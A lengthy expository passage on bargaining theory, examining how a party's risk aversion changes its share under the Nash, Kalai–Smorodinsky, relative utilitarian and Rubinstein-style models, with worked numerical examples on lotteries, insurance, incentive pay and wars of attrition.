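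For example, suppose the second party's utility rises in a straight line to 0.9 at 80 cents, then more slowly to 1 at a dollar. If the first party is risk-neutral, each cent up to 80 adds more to the second party's utility than it would to the first party's, and each cent beyond 80 adds less, so the second party gets 80 cents and the first gets 20. If the first party's utility is instead x(2 − x), which is more risk-averse, its slope at 20 cents is 1.6, while the second party's slope below 80 cents is 1.125. The first party's share therefore rises to about 44 cents, where the slopes are equal.

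The same change lowers the first party's share under the other two solutions, from 50 cents to 42 under Nash and from 53 to 42 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The relative utilitarian solution is efficient and scale-invariant but not risk-sensitive, and it is a more natural example of that combination than de Koster and colleagues' rule.

### Peitler's argument about randomising

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) argues for the relative utilitarian solution by considering how a group should evaluate lotteries. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and may use a lottery. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require a fair coin toss and rule out giving the item to either person directly. But if the arbitrator's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two direct gifts,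 so the arbitrator can't strictly prefer the toss to both. Peitler concludes that neither solution is rational.

Two of Peitler's axioms express this idea. The first requires that if the solution selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it must still select that agreement when they are available. The second requires that if the solution selects two agreements, it must also select any available lottery between them. The other axioms are efficiency, scale invariance, a form of symmetry that allows ties, and a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This last axiom allows the removal of an unselected option to change the solution only if it also changes the best outcome some party could get.

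Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all six axioms. For two parties, the proof begins with a problem in which the possible utility pairs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, a) and (a, 1), for some a between 0 and 1. Efficiency and symmetry require the solution to select both (1, a) and (a, 1). If lotteries are then allowed, the two axioms about lotteries require it to select every point on the line between them, where the utilities sum to 1 + a.

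In any other problem where each party's best case is 1 and the largest possible sum of utilities is 1 + a, all the utility pairs lie inside the region that the first problem covers with lotteries, and at least one lies on the line. By the weaker independence axiom, the solution consists of the problem's pairs on the line, which have the largest sum. Rescaling extends this to every other problem. Nash's proof also places the problem inside a symmetric region with a straight edge, but there symmetry selects the midpoint of the edge, whereas in Peitler's proof all points on the edge are equally good.

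Many people would object that the coin toss is fairer than handing the item to one person. Peitler replies that some of its appeal comes from considerations that the bargaining problem leaves out. If the two people care about being treated alike, a public toss gives them something that a direct gift doesn't. The toss also stops a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favourite and is an obvious way to break a tie. To set these considerations aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret, and doubts that we would still insist on the toss.

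The argument is stronger for an arbitrator than for two negotiators. An arbitrator makes one decision and might be expected to have consistent preferences over lotteries. Two people who reach a deal each have their own preferences, and it isn't obvious that the pair must also have joint preferences that satisfy the same axioms. Also, when two risk-averse parties divide a dollar, neither wants a lottery, so the axioms about lotteries affect that case only indirectly, through the weaker independence axiom, which carries over the answer from problems like the one with the indivisible item.

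The division also depends on the choice of scale. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of relative utilitarianism for a planner who must combine individual preferences. One sets each person's 0 and 1 at the worst and best options on the current menu, and the other at the worst and best that could arise in the setting. Suppose the parties in the running example have one dollar to divide but might have had as much as four. On the wider scale the sum is (1 − y)/4 + √y/2, which rises until y = 1, so the square-root party gets the whole dollar instead of the 25 cents it gets on the narrower scale.

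### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. It picks the efficient agreement that gives both parties equal utility gains, without first dividing each party's gain by the most that party could gain. When both utilities run from 0 to 1, it splits the dollar the same way as Kalai–Smorodinsky, so the cautious party in the running example gets 0.382.

On another utility scale, the cautious party can get the larger share. Suppose the first party's utility is still x, but the second party's is log(1 + y), using the natural logarithm and with y in dollars. Equal utility gains require 1 − y = log(1 + y), so the second party gets y ≈ 0.557, compared with 0.455 under the Nash solution. The table shows the cautious party's share against a risk-neutral opponent for three utility functions.

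| Solution | Cautious party's utility √y | Cautious party's utility y^(1/4) | Cautious party's utility log(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.455 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.276 | 0.457 |
| Relative utilitarian, scaled to the dollar | 0.250 | 0.157 | 0.443 |
| Egalitarian, utilities as written | 0.382 | 0.276 | 0.557 |

On the scale in the last column, the first cent adds almost the same utility for both parties. Each later cent adds less for the cautious party, so it needs more money for the same gain in utility. With utility y, it would have got half the dollar, so being more risk-averse gets it almost 6 cents more, at its opponent's expense.

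The advantage depends on how the cautious party's utility is scaled. Dividing log(1 + y) by log 2, so that the whole dollar has a utility of 1 for both parties, lowers the cautious party's share to 0.457. Multiplying log(1 + y) by ten instead lowers it to about 0.09. The party would make the same choices among gambles under all three scales, so its attitude to risk doesn't determine which one is right. Equalising gains therefore requires some other way of comparing the parties' utilities.

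## When agreements are lotteries, caution can help (from 1982)

The theorems about the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume riskless agreements, but many deals leave the parties unsure what they will get. Business partners agree on shares of a profit they can't predict, and two heirs who want the same painting may toss a coin for it. In 1982, Roth and Rothblum showed that if agreements can be lotteries, then under the Nash solution greater risk aversion can help a party, hurt it or make no difference. Risk aversion helps when the agreement might leave the party worse off than disagreement would, because a cautious party needs better terms to accept that risk.

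### A lottery for one prize

Suppose two parties want a prize that they cannot divide. They can agree on a lottery that the first party wins with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If each party's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, their expected utilities are p and 1 − p. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be their utilities from disagreement on the same scales. The Nash solution maximises

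(p − δ₁)(1 − p − δ₂).

The two gains always add up to 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

p = (1 + δ₁ − δ₂)/2.

This assumes that δ₁ + δ₂ is less than 1, since otherwise no lottery makes both parties better off than disagreement. If the formula gives a negative number, the solution is p = 0, and if it gives a number above 1, the solution is p = 1.

The first party's attitude to risk affects p only through δ₁. Suppose the party becomes more risk-averse while its utilities for losing and winning stay at 0 and 1. Then δ₁ rises if disagreement is better than losing but worse than winning, falls if disagreement is worse than losing, and stays at zero if the two are equally good.

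Losing is worse than disagreement if, for example, the winner gets $100, the loser gets nothing, and each party gets $25 if they fail to agree. Two risk-neutral parties each have δ = 0.25, so they toss a fair coin. If the first party's utility is the square root of its money instead, δ₁ = √25/√100 = 0.5, and its probability of winning rises to 0.625.

The better odds only partly make up for the risk. The square-root party values a fair coin toss for $100 at $25, the same as it gets from disagreement, so it would gain nothing by agreeing to one. It values a 62.5% chance of $100 at about $39, or $14 more than disagreement. A risk-neutral party in its place would value the fair toss at $50, or $25 more than disagreement.

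Further caution improves the first party's odds only up to a point. With the utility y^(1/4), the first party wins 73% of the time. If the exponent falls below about 0.21, no lottery suits both parties, and each takes its $25.

If disagreement pays nothing, losing the lottery is no worse than failing to agree. Both δs are then zero, and p = ½ however risk-averse either party is. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that risk aversion makes no difference here because it affects only trade-offs among three or more outcomes, and each party faces just two. The size of each party's prize doesn't matter either, because the Nash solution is scale-invariant.

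In the third case, losing is better than disagreement. The winner gets $100, the loser gets $25, and both get nothing if the talks fail. On the scale that runs from losing to winning, disagreement now has a negative utility. It is (0 − 25)/75 = −1/3 for the risk-neutral party and (0 − 5)/5 = −1 for the square-root party. The formula gives

p = (1 − 1 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6,

so the cautious party wins only about 17% of the time, compared with 50% if it were risk-neutral. With the utility y^(1/4), it never wins. It takes $25 for certain and the opponent takes $100.

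The cautious party faces the same penalty here as in the riskless theorem, because the worst that can happen to them is no deal. In the first case, agreeing was a gamble that they could avoid by refusing.

The test applies to each party separately. Suppose the loser of the lottery gets nothing, and disagreement would give the first party $25 and the second party nothing. Then δ₂ = 0 whatever the second party's attitude to risk. The first party's probability of winning is 0.625 if it is risk-neutral and 0.75 if it has the square-root utility.

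According to Roth, all the standard axiomatic models broadly predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage unless an agreement might turn out worse than disagreement, though the size of the effect can differ between them. When losing is worse than disagreement, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the square-root party the same 62.5% chance of winning as the Nash solution. When the loser gets $25 and disagreement pays nothing, it gives that party a 40% chance, compared with 17% under the Nash solution.

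### When disagreement is a gamble

Roth and Rothblum's conditions cover cases where the parties know exactly what they will get if they don't agree. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, allowed disagreement to be risky too. Greater caution in one party can still leave its opponent worse off, but this is less likely when disagreement is risky, because the cautious party also dislikes the risk of refusing a deal.

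The table shows how much this matters in the lottery for $100 or nothing. The first party has the square-root utility and the second is risk-neutral. In each row, each party's fallback is worth $25 on average. If the first party were risk-neutral, its probability of winning would be 0.5 in every row.

| First party's fallback | Its disagreement utility δ₁ | Its probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
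| $25 for certain | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Even chance of $50 or nothing | 0.35 | 0.552 |
| One-in-four chance of $100 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| One-in-eight chance of $200 | 0.18 | 0.463 |

In the third row, the fallback involves the same two prizes as the agreement, so attitudes to risk don't affect the result. In the last row, the fallback is riskier than the agreement, and caution is a disadvantage even though losing the agreed lottery is worse than the fallback's average value.

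Caution can't help if the agreement is riskless and only disagreement is a gamble. Suppose a claimant and an estate dispute $100, and a court will award the whole sum to one of them with equal probability unless they settle. The estate is risk-neutral, and the claimant has a square-root utility function. The claimant values going to court at only $25, and the Nash solution gives it a settlement of about $37. A risk-neutral claimant would not take less than $50. Lippman and McCardle modelled an inheritance dispute in more detail, for an heir with a claim to a large fortune, by placing several Nash bargains inside one decision tree.

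The claimant's caution costs it money in two ways. Even if the court were sure to award it $25, the riskless theorem would apply, and a more cautious claimant would get no better a settlement. A more cautious claimant also values the court's coin toss at less than $25, so its fallback is worse, and under the Nash solution a worse fallback never improves a party's share.

### Sharing a pie of uncertain size

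Partners in a joint venture usually have to agree on their shares before they know what the venture will earn. In *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee and Watt, 2010), the parties agree on a rule that fixes each party's amount for every possible size of the pie. Under the Nash solution, the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities must be the same at every size. If the ratio differed between two sizes, both parties could gain by trading money at one size for money at the other.

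When one party is risk-neutral, its marginal utility is constant, so the other party's must be constant too. The risk-averse party therefore gets a fixed amount w whatever happens, and the risk-neutral party takes the rest, or makes up the difference if the pie turns out smaller than w. If the pie is worth $100 on average and disagreement pays nothing, w maximises u(w)·(100 − w), which is the Nash product for a riskless $100. A party with square-root utility gets $33, the same as if the pie carried no risk. Greater risk aversion lowers w, as in the riskless theorem.

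Baqaee and Watt prove a similar result for parties who disagree about how large the pie is likely to be. The risk-averse party may then accept some risk, because it would rather receive its money when the pie is a size it considers likely, but its expected amount still falls as it becomes more risk-averse. They conjecture that the same holds when both parties are risk-averse, but could not prove it.

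When both parties are risk-averse, a party's expected amount of money doesn't fully measure how well it does, because the amount of risk each bears also changes. In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues show how to treat such problems as the division of a riskless sum. They assume that both parties' risk tolerance, the inverse of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, rises with income at the same rate. The parties' certainty equivalents then add up to the same total under every efficient way of sharing the risk. The parties can be treated as dividing the net surplus, which is that total minus the certainty equivalents of their fallbacks.

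Greater risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining position, which helps the opponent. It also changes the net surplus, which can help or hurt the opponent. A risky pie is worth less to a more cautious pair, so the total shrinks. But if the cautious party's fallback is also risky, the fallback is worth less to that party too, and the net surplus may grow.

Constant absolute risk aversion, where the Arrow–Pratt coefficient doesn't change with income, is a special case with a simple formula. If the coefficients are r₁ and r₂ and the size of the pie is normally distributed, the total certainty equivalent is the pie's average size minus half its variance times

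r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

Suppose the pie's average is 4 and its variance is 8, in thousands of dollars, both risk-aversion coefficients are 1, and disagreement pays nothing. The parties' certainty equivalents total $2,000, or $1,000 each. If the second party's coefficient doubles, the total falls to about $1,330, and the first party's certainty equivalent falls to $750. With a riskless pie of $2,000, the same change would have raised the first party's share from $1,000 to about $1,160.

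The second party hasn't gained at its opponent's expense, however. Its certainty equivalent falls to about $590, and its average income from the deal falls from $2,000 to about $1,470. It now bears a third of the risk instead of half, and the first party bears the rest. This harm differs from that in the lottery for a prize, where any chance of winning that one party lost went to the other.

Li and colleagues find that a party's greater caution is most likely to hurt its opponent if the pie is very risky, the party's own fallback is fairly safe, and the party is much less risk-averse than its opponent. The less risk-averse party bears most of the risk, so its attitude to risk has a large effect on the pie's combined value to the two parties. If the opponent is risk-neutral, it bears all the risk however cautious the party is, so the combined value doesn't change and the opponent never loses.

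Risk can also strengthen the party that bears it. White, in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that a risk-averse party typically negotiates a larger payment when its payoff from agreement is risky than when it is certain. For example, suppose a party with square-root utility bargains with a risk-neutral one over $100 and gets $33. If a coin toss after the agreement will add $20 to its payment or take $20 away, the payment it negotiates rises to about $37.

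This happens because the coin toss makes the party bolder. It lowers the party's expected utility from the deal, so the party has less to lose if the talks fail. It also makes an extra dollar more valuable on average, because a dollar is worth much more to the party after a loss than after a win. Economists call this second effect prudence, and it also explains why people save more when their future income is uncertain. In this example, the larger payment more than makes up for the risk. The party would accept about $34 for certain in place of $37 plus or minus $20, so it is slightly better off than it was with a certain $33. White shows that this can happen when a party's absolute risk aversion falls as its income rises, as it does with square-root utility.

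White's comparison implies that a party with a risky payoff isn't necessarily in a weak position. It does not show that becoming more cautious helps, because it changes the risk and holds the party's attitude to risk fixed.

### Insurance and incentive pay

Insurance involves risk, but Kihlstrom and Roth (1982), in *Risk aversion and the negotiation of insurance contracts*, found that caution hurts a client who bargains with a risk-neutral insurer. The more risk-averse the client is, the more the insurer gains. This is because the contract removes the client's risk, so the client faces a gamble only if the two sides fail to agree.

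Suppose the client has $100 and an even chance of losing $64. Full cover costs the insurer $32 on average. A client with square-root utility values its uninsured position at $64, although that position is worth $68 on average, so there is $4 to bargain over. The Nash solution is full cover at a premium of about $34. A more risk-averse client, with logarithmic utility, values the uninsured position at only $60 and pays about $36. The insurer's expected profit doubles from about $2 to about $4. In a competitive market with risk-neutral insurers, both clients would pay $32.

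Li and colleagues extend the result to a risk-averse insurer with enough wealth to pay any claim, under the same assumption about risk tolerance. Here the client's greater caution reduces the total certainty equivalent, because the client still bears some risk, but it reduces the client's value of remaining uninsured even more, because an uninsured client bears all the risk. The net surplus therefore grows, and the insurer gains from both the larger surplus and the client's weaker position. Boonen (2025) studies contracts that cover a fixed proportion of each loss and derives the exact condition under which a risk-averse client and a risk-averse insurer have nothing to gain from one.

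Incentive pay can go either way. In another model by Li and colleagues, a risk-neutral firm bargains with an agent whose constant absolute risk aversion is r. The agent's output is its effort plus a random term with variance σ², and an effort of e costs it e²/2. The firm cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a fraction of output. Under the Nash solution, this fraction is 1/(1 + rσ²), and the total surplus is half as large:

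1/(2(1 + rσ²)).

A firm that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would choose the same fraction and keep the whole surplus. It would always prefer a less cautious agent, because the surplus falls as r rises. A firm that has to bargain gets only part of the surplus, but its share is larger when the agent is more cautious.

With a risk-neutral agent, the firm's payoff is 0.25. If the agent's risk aversion, r, rises to 1 and the variance of output is 0.01, the firm's payoff rises to about 0.26. With a variance of 1, the same change lowers its payoff to about 0.13, because performance pay exposes the agent to a lot of risk, which halves the surplus. So the agent's caution benefits the firm in jobs where output closely follows effort, as in the riskless theorem, but not in jobs where luck matters more.

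### When only the party knows how cautious it is

All these results assume that each party knows how risk-averse the other is. This assumption matters most when caution helps, because a party then has a reason to exaggerate its caution. In the lottery for $100 with a fallback of $25 each, suppose the parties reported their disagreement utilities and applied the Nash formula. A risk-neutral party that claimed to have the utility y^0.6 would raise its probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.59, and its opponent would have no way to check the claim.

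van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, use nearly the same example, with a dollar that the parties can't divide and 25 cents each if they fail to agree. They ask what rule for choosing lotteries would give the parties no reason to lie. Suppose the rule must treat the parties symmetrically and never end in disagreement, and that both parties are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement. Then the rule must give each party an even chance, and their actual degrees of risk aversion make no difference. (The square-root party is just too cautious for this example, since it is indifferent between the coin toss and 25 cents.)

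If disagreement never happens, a party cares only about its chance of winning. If one party's attitude to risk also gives no information about the other's, every party would make the report with the best expected chance, whatever its true attitude. So all reports must give the same expected chance.

Van Damme and Lang prove that correlation between the parties' attitudes to risk makes no difference when the efficient agreements lie on a straight line, as they do with a single prize. This holds even if cautious parties usually face bold opponents, which makes a party's claim to be cautious more believable when its opponent claims to be bold. One party's chance of winning is always the other's chance of losing, so choosing what to report is a game in which the parties' payoffs always add up to the same total. Each party can guarantee itself a certain average payoff in such a game, whatever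 its attitude to risk. If any type of party got more than this guarantee, the opponent would on average get less than its own guarantee, which is impossible. So every type gets the same expected payoff.

The proof assumes that there are two parties and that every combination of their possible attitudes has some chance of occurring. With three parties and correlated attitudes, an efficient rule can respond to how cautious they are. It can also do so with two parties if a good compromise exists alongside the two extreme outcomes, so that the efficient agreements no longer lie on a straight line. In that case, the parties' attitudes must also be correlated, and each party must have at least three possible types.

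The rule must also avoid disagreement entirely, because even a small chance of it would let the rule respond to risk aversion. A truly cautious party loses less than a bold one when disagreement leaves it with a certain 25 cents instead of the lottery. A rule could therefore offer better odds to a party that claims to be cautious, but attach a small risk of disagreement that a bold party would not want to take. Two existing solutions for bargaining with private information, one by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and the other by Roger Myerson, do respond to risk aversion in the dollar example when the parties' attitudes are independent, but only by allowing some disagreement.

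van Damme and Lang prefer to give up the response to risk aversion, because two parties who had just failed to agree would both want to reopen the talks. If they can do so, the threat of disagreement isn't credible, and a bold party can safely claim to be cautious. The advantage of caution in Roth and Rothblum's first case therefore depends on the opponent knowing about it, or on the parties being able to commit themselves to walking away.

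## Offers, delay, breakdown and misreported preferences (from 1979)

Nash's axioms determine the terms of a deal but do not describe the talks that lead to it. To see how risk aversion might cost a party money, economists have modelled the talks as a series of offers, a pair of demands, or a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. In most models where a rejected offer or a tough demand can end the talks, the risk-averse party gets less. When disagreement only causes delay, the effect of risk aversion depends on what else changes with it, and in one model a party does worse when its opponent is more risk-averse.

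### Offers with a chance of breakdown

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers, both based on a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In one of them, there is a fixed probability after each rejection that the talks end for good. For example, two firms might be bargaining over a new technology when a third firm makes it obsolete. If the talks continue, the party that rejected the last offer makes the next one, and there is no limit on the number of rounds.

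The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is its best course at every stage, even stages the talks never reach. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out.

In the running example, let δ be the probability that the talks survive a rejection. Let x be the risk-neutral party's share when it makes the offer and y its share when the square-root party does. Each offer is just good enough for the other party to accept. The risk-neutral party is indifferent between y now and a chance δ of x in the next round, so y = δx. The square-root party is indifferent between its two options when

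√(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y).

Squaring this and substituting δx for y gives 1 − x = δ²(1 − δx), so

x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

| Chance of breakdown after a rejection | Risk-neutral party's share if it opens | Its share if the square-root party opens | Opening party's share if both were risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.526 |
| 1% | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.503 |
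| Approaching zero | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

When the chance of breakdown is large, making the first offer is a big advantage, because the other party is reluctant to risk breakdown by making a counter-offer. As the chance shrinks, the advantage disappears and the shares approach the Nash solution of two-thirds and one-third.

The two conditions explain why. Moving from the square-root party's offer to the risk-neutral party's offer multiplies the risk-neutral party's utility by 1/δ and the square-root party's utility by δ. These factors cancel in the Nash product, so it is the same for both offers. The Nash solution always lies between the two offers, so they converge on it as δ approaches 1. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) uses this argument for utility functions in general.

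The conditions also fit Zeuthen's account of concessions, because the highest risk that each party would run rather than accept the other's offer equals the chance of breakdown. In this equilibrium the other party accepts the first offer, so the talks never break down. The risk matters only because it determines what each party would accept. This partly answers Volij and Winter's objection that Nash's model contains no probability of failure.

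Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other equilibrium exists. Let m be the smallest share that the risk-neutral party could get in any equilibrium when it opens, and let M be the highest utility that the square-root party could get when it opens. After rejecting an offer, the square-root party can expect at most δM, so it accepts anything better than that. The risk-neutral party is therefore sure of at least 1 − (δM)². And since the risk-neutral party can reject an offer and expect at least δm, M is at most √(1 − δm). Combining the two gives

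m ≥ 1 − δ²(1 − δm),

which means that m is at least (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). The same reasoning shows that the risk-neutral party's largest possible share is no higher than this.

The result is less robust than the proof might suggest. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of disagreement reduces each party's utility by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium, because gaining one cent isn't worth a round of disagreement to anyone. They also report an example by Shaked with three risk-neutral parties, in which every division of the pie is an equilibrium if a round of disagreement reduces the pie's value by no more than half. If only one party could make offers, it would take the whole pie whatever its opponent's attitude to risk.

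### Demands and toughness

Nash himself described a different process in 1953, in which each party makes a single demand and the parties are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. Suppose they don't know the exact size of the pie. If the pie covers both demands, each party gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Let P(x + y) be the probability that the pie covers demands of x and y. The first party chooses x to maximise u(x)·P(x + y), which requires

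u′(x)/u(x) = −P′(x + y)/P(x + y).

The right side is the same for the second party, because adding a cent to either demand raises the risk by the same amount. The two parties are therefore equally bold at these demands. As the uncertainty shrinks, the sum of the demands approaches the whole pie, and the division approaches the Nash solution.

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) proposes a model in which bargaining sometimes breaks down. Each party chooses how tough to be. The tougher a party is relative to its opponent, the larger its share, but toughness on either side makes breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, and two parties with the same utility function split the pie evenly.

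In Rasmusen's first example, the parties' shares are proportional to their toughness, and the probability of breakdown is their total toughness divided by 12. Two risk-neutral parties each choose a toughness of 3, so the talks fail half the time. If one party is instead risk-averse, with square-root utility, it chooses about 2.1 and the other chooses about 2.9. The risk-averse party's share falls to 41%, a smaller penalty than under the Nash solution, and its restraint lowers the probability of breakdown to 41%.

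Another set of rules leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In a model by Hervé Moulin, the parties first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and each bid is a probability. If the other party rejects the proposal, it can make a counter-proposal, which takes effect only with a probability equal to the winning bid. The counter-proposal could claim the whole pie, so the opening proposal must be worth as much to the other party as that chance of getting the whole pie. In the running example, both parties bid 0.618, and the square-root party gets 38 cents of the dollar. Binmore and colleagues question whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

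### When the only cost is delay

In Rubinstein's original model the talks can't break down, but the parties are impatient. If each party multiplies its utility by δ for every round of delay, the equations and the shares are the same as before. With δ = 0.9, the risk-neutral party gets 70.1 cents if it makes the first offer.

The parties in this model face no gamble, although this looks like another case of caution being a disadvantage. They know the rules and each other's preferences, and they agree at once. In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (Roth 1978), the value of taking part in a bargain depends on a party's "strategic risk posture", its attitude to the uncertainty of bargaining itself. In the game of offers and delay, the strategic risk is that agreement will come late.

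Roth (1985), in *A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining*, found that greater risk aversion lowers a party's share in this game too, and reached the same conclusion in 1989. The 1985 proof sets the utility of getting nothing at zero and makes the party more risk averse by replacing its utility u with an increasing concave function k(u), while the discount factor δ stays the same. If the party could get an amount with utility u in the next round, it would originally accept an amount with utility δu now. After the change, accepting that amount is worth k(δu) and waiting is worth δk(u). Since k is concave and k(0) = 0, k(δu) is at least as large as δk(u), so the party would now accept a smaller offer.

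That step shows that the party has also become less patient. With δ = 0.9, a party with linear utility would accept as little as 90 cents now instead of a dollar in the next round. A party with square-root utility would accept as little as 81 cents, because √0.81 = 0.9. Asking the parties to choose between sure payments at different dates would reveal this difference without any lotteries.

Osborne makes this point against Roth's comparison in the 1985 chapter *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*. If a party becomes more risk-averse but its preferences among certain outcomes stay the same, including outcomes at different dates, its opponent's payoff doesn't change in any equilibrium where neither party randomises, because each party is then comparing only certain outcomes.

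To apply this to the example, we need a square-root party that is as patient as the risk-neutral one. It should be indifferent between 90 cents today and a dollar in the next round, so its discount factor has to be √0.9, or about 0.949. Its condition for accepting an offer is then

√(1 − x) = √0.9 · √(1 − y),

which simplifies to 1 − x = 0.9(1 − y), the condition for a risk-neutral party. The opening party gets 52.6 cents and the other gets 47.4, exactly as if both were risk-neutral. The whole penalty in the earlier calculation came from the party's extra impatience.

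Roth and Osborne therefore disagree about what to hold fixed when a party becomes more risk-averse. Roth holds fixed the discount factor for utility, and Osborne holds fixed the party's choices among dated sums. Binmore and colleagues give a reason to prefer Osborne's comparison when delay is the only cost. They note that any discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences over dated sums if we adjust the curve of the utility function to match. Keeping the same discount factor while the curve changes therefore need not mean keeping the same degree of patience.

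Osborne inferred that risk aversion can affect the outcome only if the parties randomise, but this does not apply to the model with breakdown. There, chance itself supplies a gamble each time a party rejects an offer. The continuation probability is also a fact about the situation and is the same whoever is bargaining, so holding it fixed is the natural comparison. (For the same game of offers and delay, Volij and Winter replace expected utility with another theory of risk.)

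### An example in which caution appears to help

Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008), in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, give an example in which a party's share rises as that party becomes more risk-averse. They say this contradicts Roth's 1985 theorem. The example uses utility functions from the hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) family, which includes linear and power functions.

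One party is risk-neutral and makes the first offer. The other has an endowment of 95 cents apart from the dollar they are dividing. If w is its endowment plus its share, in dollars, its utility is proportional to

(w − γ)^(1 − γ).

The utility function is linear when γ = 0 and becomes more risk-averse as γ rises. Both parties discount utility at 1% per round. The party with the endowment gets 2 cents when γ = 0 and about 4.3 cents when γ = 0.95.

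The starting point is odd, since two equally patient, risk-neutral parties would usually split a dollar almost evenly. It arises because the model discounts the utility of the endowment as well as that of the share. The risk-neutral version of this party is therefore desperate to settle, because a round of delay costs it 1% of about 98 cents, although it is bargaining over only 3 of them.

Raising γ makes the party more patient about small sums as well as more averse to risk, and the extra patience raises its share. When γ = 0.95, the utility of the endowment alone is zero, so delay reduces only the value of the share. The risk-neutral party would accept 2 cents now unless it could get at least 3 cents in the next round, whereas the risk-averse party would wait for 2.5 cents.

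Kohlscheen and O'Connell trace the conflict to Roth's assumption that the utility of getting nothing is zero both before and after the change. They are right that the assumption loses generality. The zero of a utility scale is usually arbitrary, but multiplying utility by a discount factor makes it meaningful, because delay does not change the value of an outcome with zero utility. Zero is also the utility of never agreeing. Never agreeing is as bad for this party as losing its whole endowment when γ = 0, but no worse than keeping the endowment and getting none of the dollar when γ = 0.95.

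The example combines greater caution with a much better fallback, a combination that the theorems for Nash's solution exclude. If we keep the original fallback and replace linear utility with √w, the party's share falls from 2 cents to nothing. The example is a good warning about discounted utility, but it doesn't show that caution helps when other conditions stay the same.

The same paper raises a problem for examples with power utilities. A party with utility y^b has a relative risk aversion of 1 − b, and its share approaches zero as its relative risk aversion approaches 1. Above 1, getting nothing would be infinitely bad, so the solution no longer behaves well. But Kohlscheen and O'Connell report that most empirical estimates of relative risk aversion are above 1. A realistic application would have to include the party's other wealth, which reduces the disadvantage of risk aversion.

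### Patience, breakdown and outside offers

Many real negotiations involve both delay and a chance of breakdown. Binmore and colleagues let breakdown arrive at a rate λ and let party i discount its utility at a rate ρᵢ. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which party i's weight is

1/(λ + ρᵢ).

Suppose both parties get nothing if they disagree, and the risk-neutral party discounts at 10% a year and the square-root party at 5%. If breakdown is impossible, the square-root party has twice the weight, which exactly offsets its risk aversion, and each party gets half. If the breakdown rate λ is 0.9 a year, the weights are almost equal, and the square-root party's share falls to about 34%. Greater patience can therefore compensate for risk aversion, but it helps little when breakdown is a much bigger concern than delay.

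The source of the pressure to agree also determines the disagreement point. Suppose the square-root party could leave the talks for an offer worth 30 cents elsewhere. If the parties are equally impatient, delay is the only pressure to agree and the time between offers is negligible, this outside offer makes no difference, because the party can get 33 cents by staying and its threat to leave isn't credible. An outside offer of 40 cents would raise its share to exactly 40. But if the party would receive the 30 cents after an accidental breakdown, and fear of breakdown is the only pressure to agree, then 30 cents is the disagreement point and the Nash solution would give the party 62 cents. An analyst who saw that result but treated the 30 cents as an outside offer could easily mistake a cautious bargainer for a bold one.

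### Waiting for the other side to give in

Osborne's own model is a war of attrition in which both parties randomise, so that risk aversion can matter even when preferences over outcomes that are certain stay the same. The parties could produce a steady flow of output from time 0 to time 1, but they can't start until they agree on how to divide it. Each demands the same share, which is more than half, and the dispute ends only when one accepts the other's demand.

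Suppose each party demands two-thirds. A party that gives in at time t gets a third of the remaining output, and its opponent gets two-thirds. Holding out is a gamble, since the party gives up some output for certain in the hope that the other will concede. A risk-neutral party will wait if its opponent concedes at a rate of 1/(1 − t). A party whose utility is the square root of its total output needs a rate about 21% higher. More risk-averse parties therefore give in earlier.

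Nobody can be expected to concede at the very start, because the opponent would then do better to wait a moment. In equilibrium, the parties concede at random times, and on average they waste some of the output even if they are identical.

In one version of the model, each party meets an opponent drawn at random from a single population. If everyone is risk-neutral, each person expects a third of the total output, the same as from conceding at once. If half of them become more cautious and have the square-root utility, that half must concede faster to keep one another willing to wait. The risk-neutral half then gains by holding out, and each member's expected output rises from 0.333 to about 0.356. An opponent's greater caution therefore helps in this version, as it does in Nash's model.

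The result reverses when the opponents come from a separate population. For example, employers might bargain with unions that are all risk-neutral, while half the employers are risk-neutral and half are risk-averse, with the square-root utility. At first, the unions have to concede fast enough to keep the risk-averse employers willing to wait, which benefits the risk-neutral employers. By time 0.5, all the risk-averse employers have conceded. The unions then concede more slowly, since the remaining employers need less encouragement to wait.

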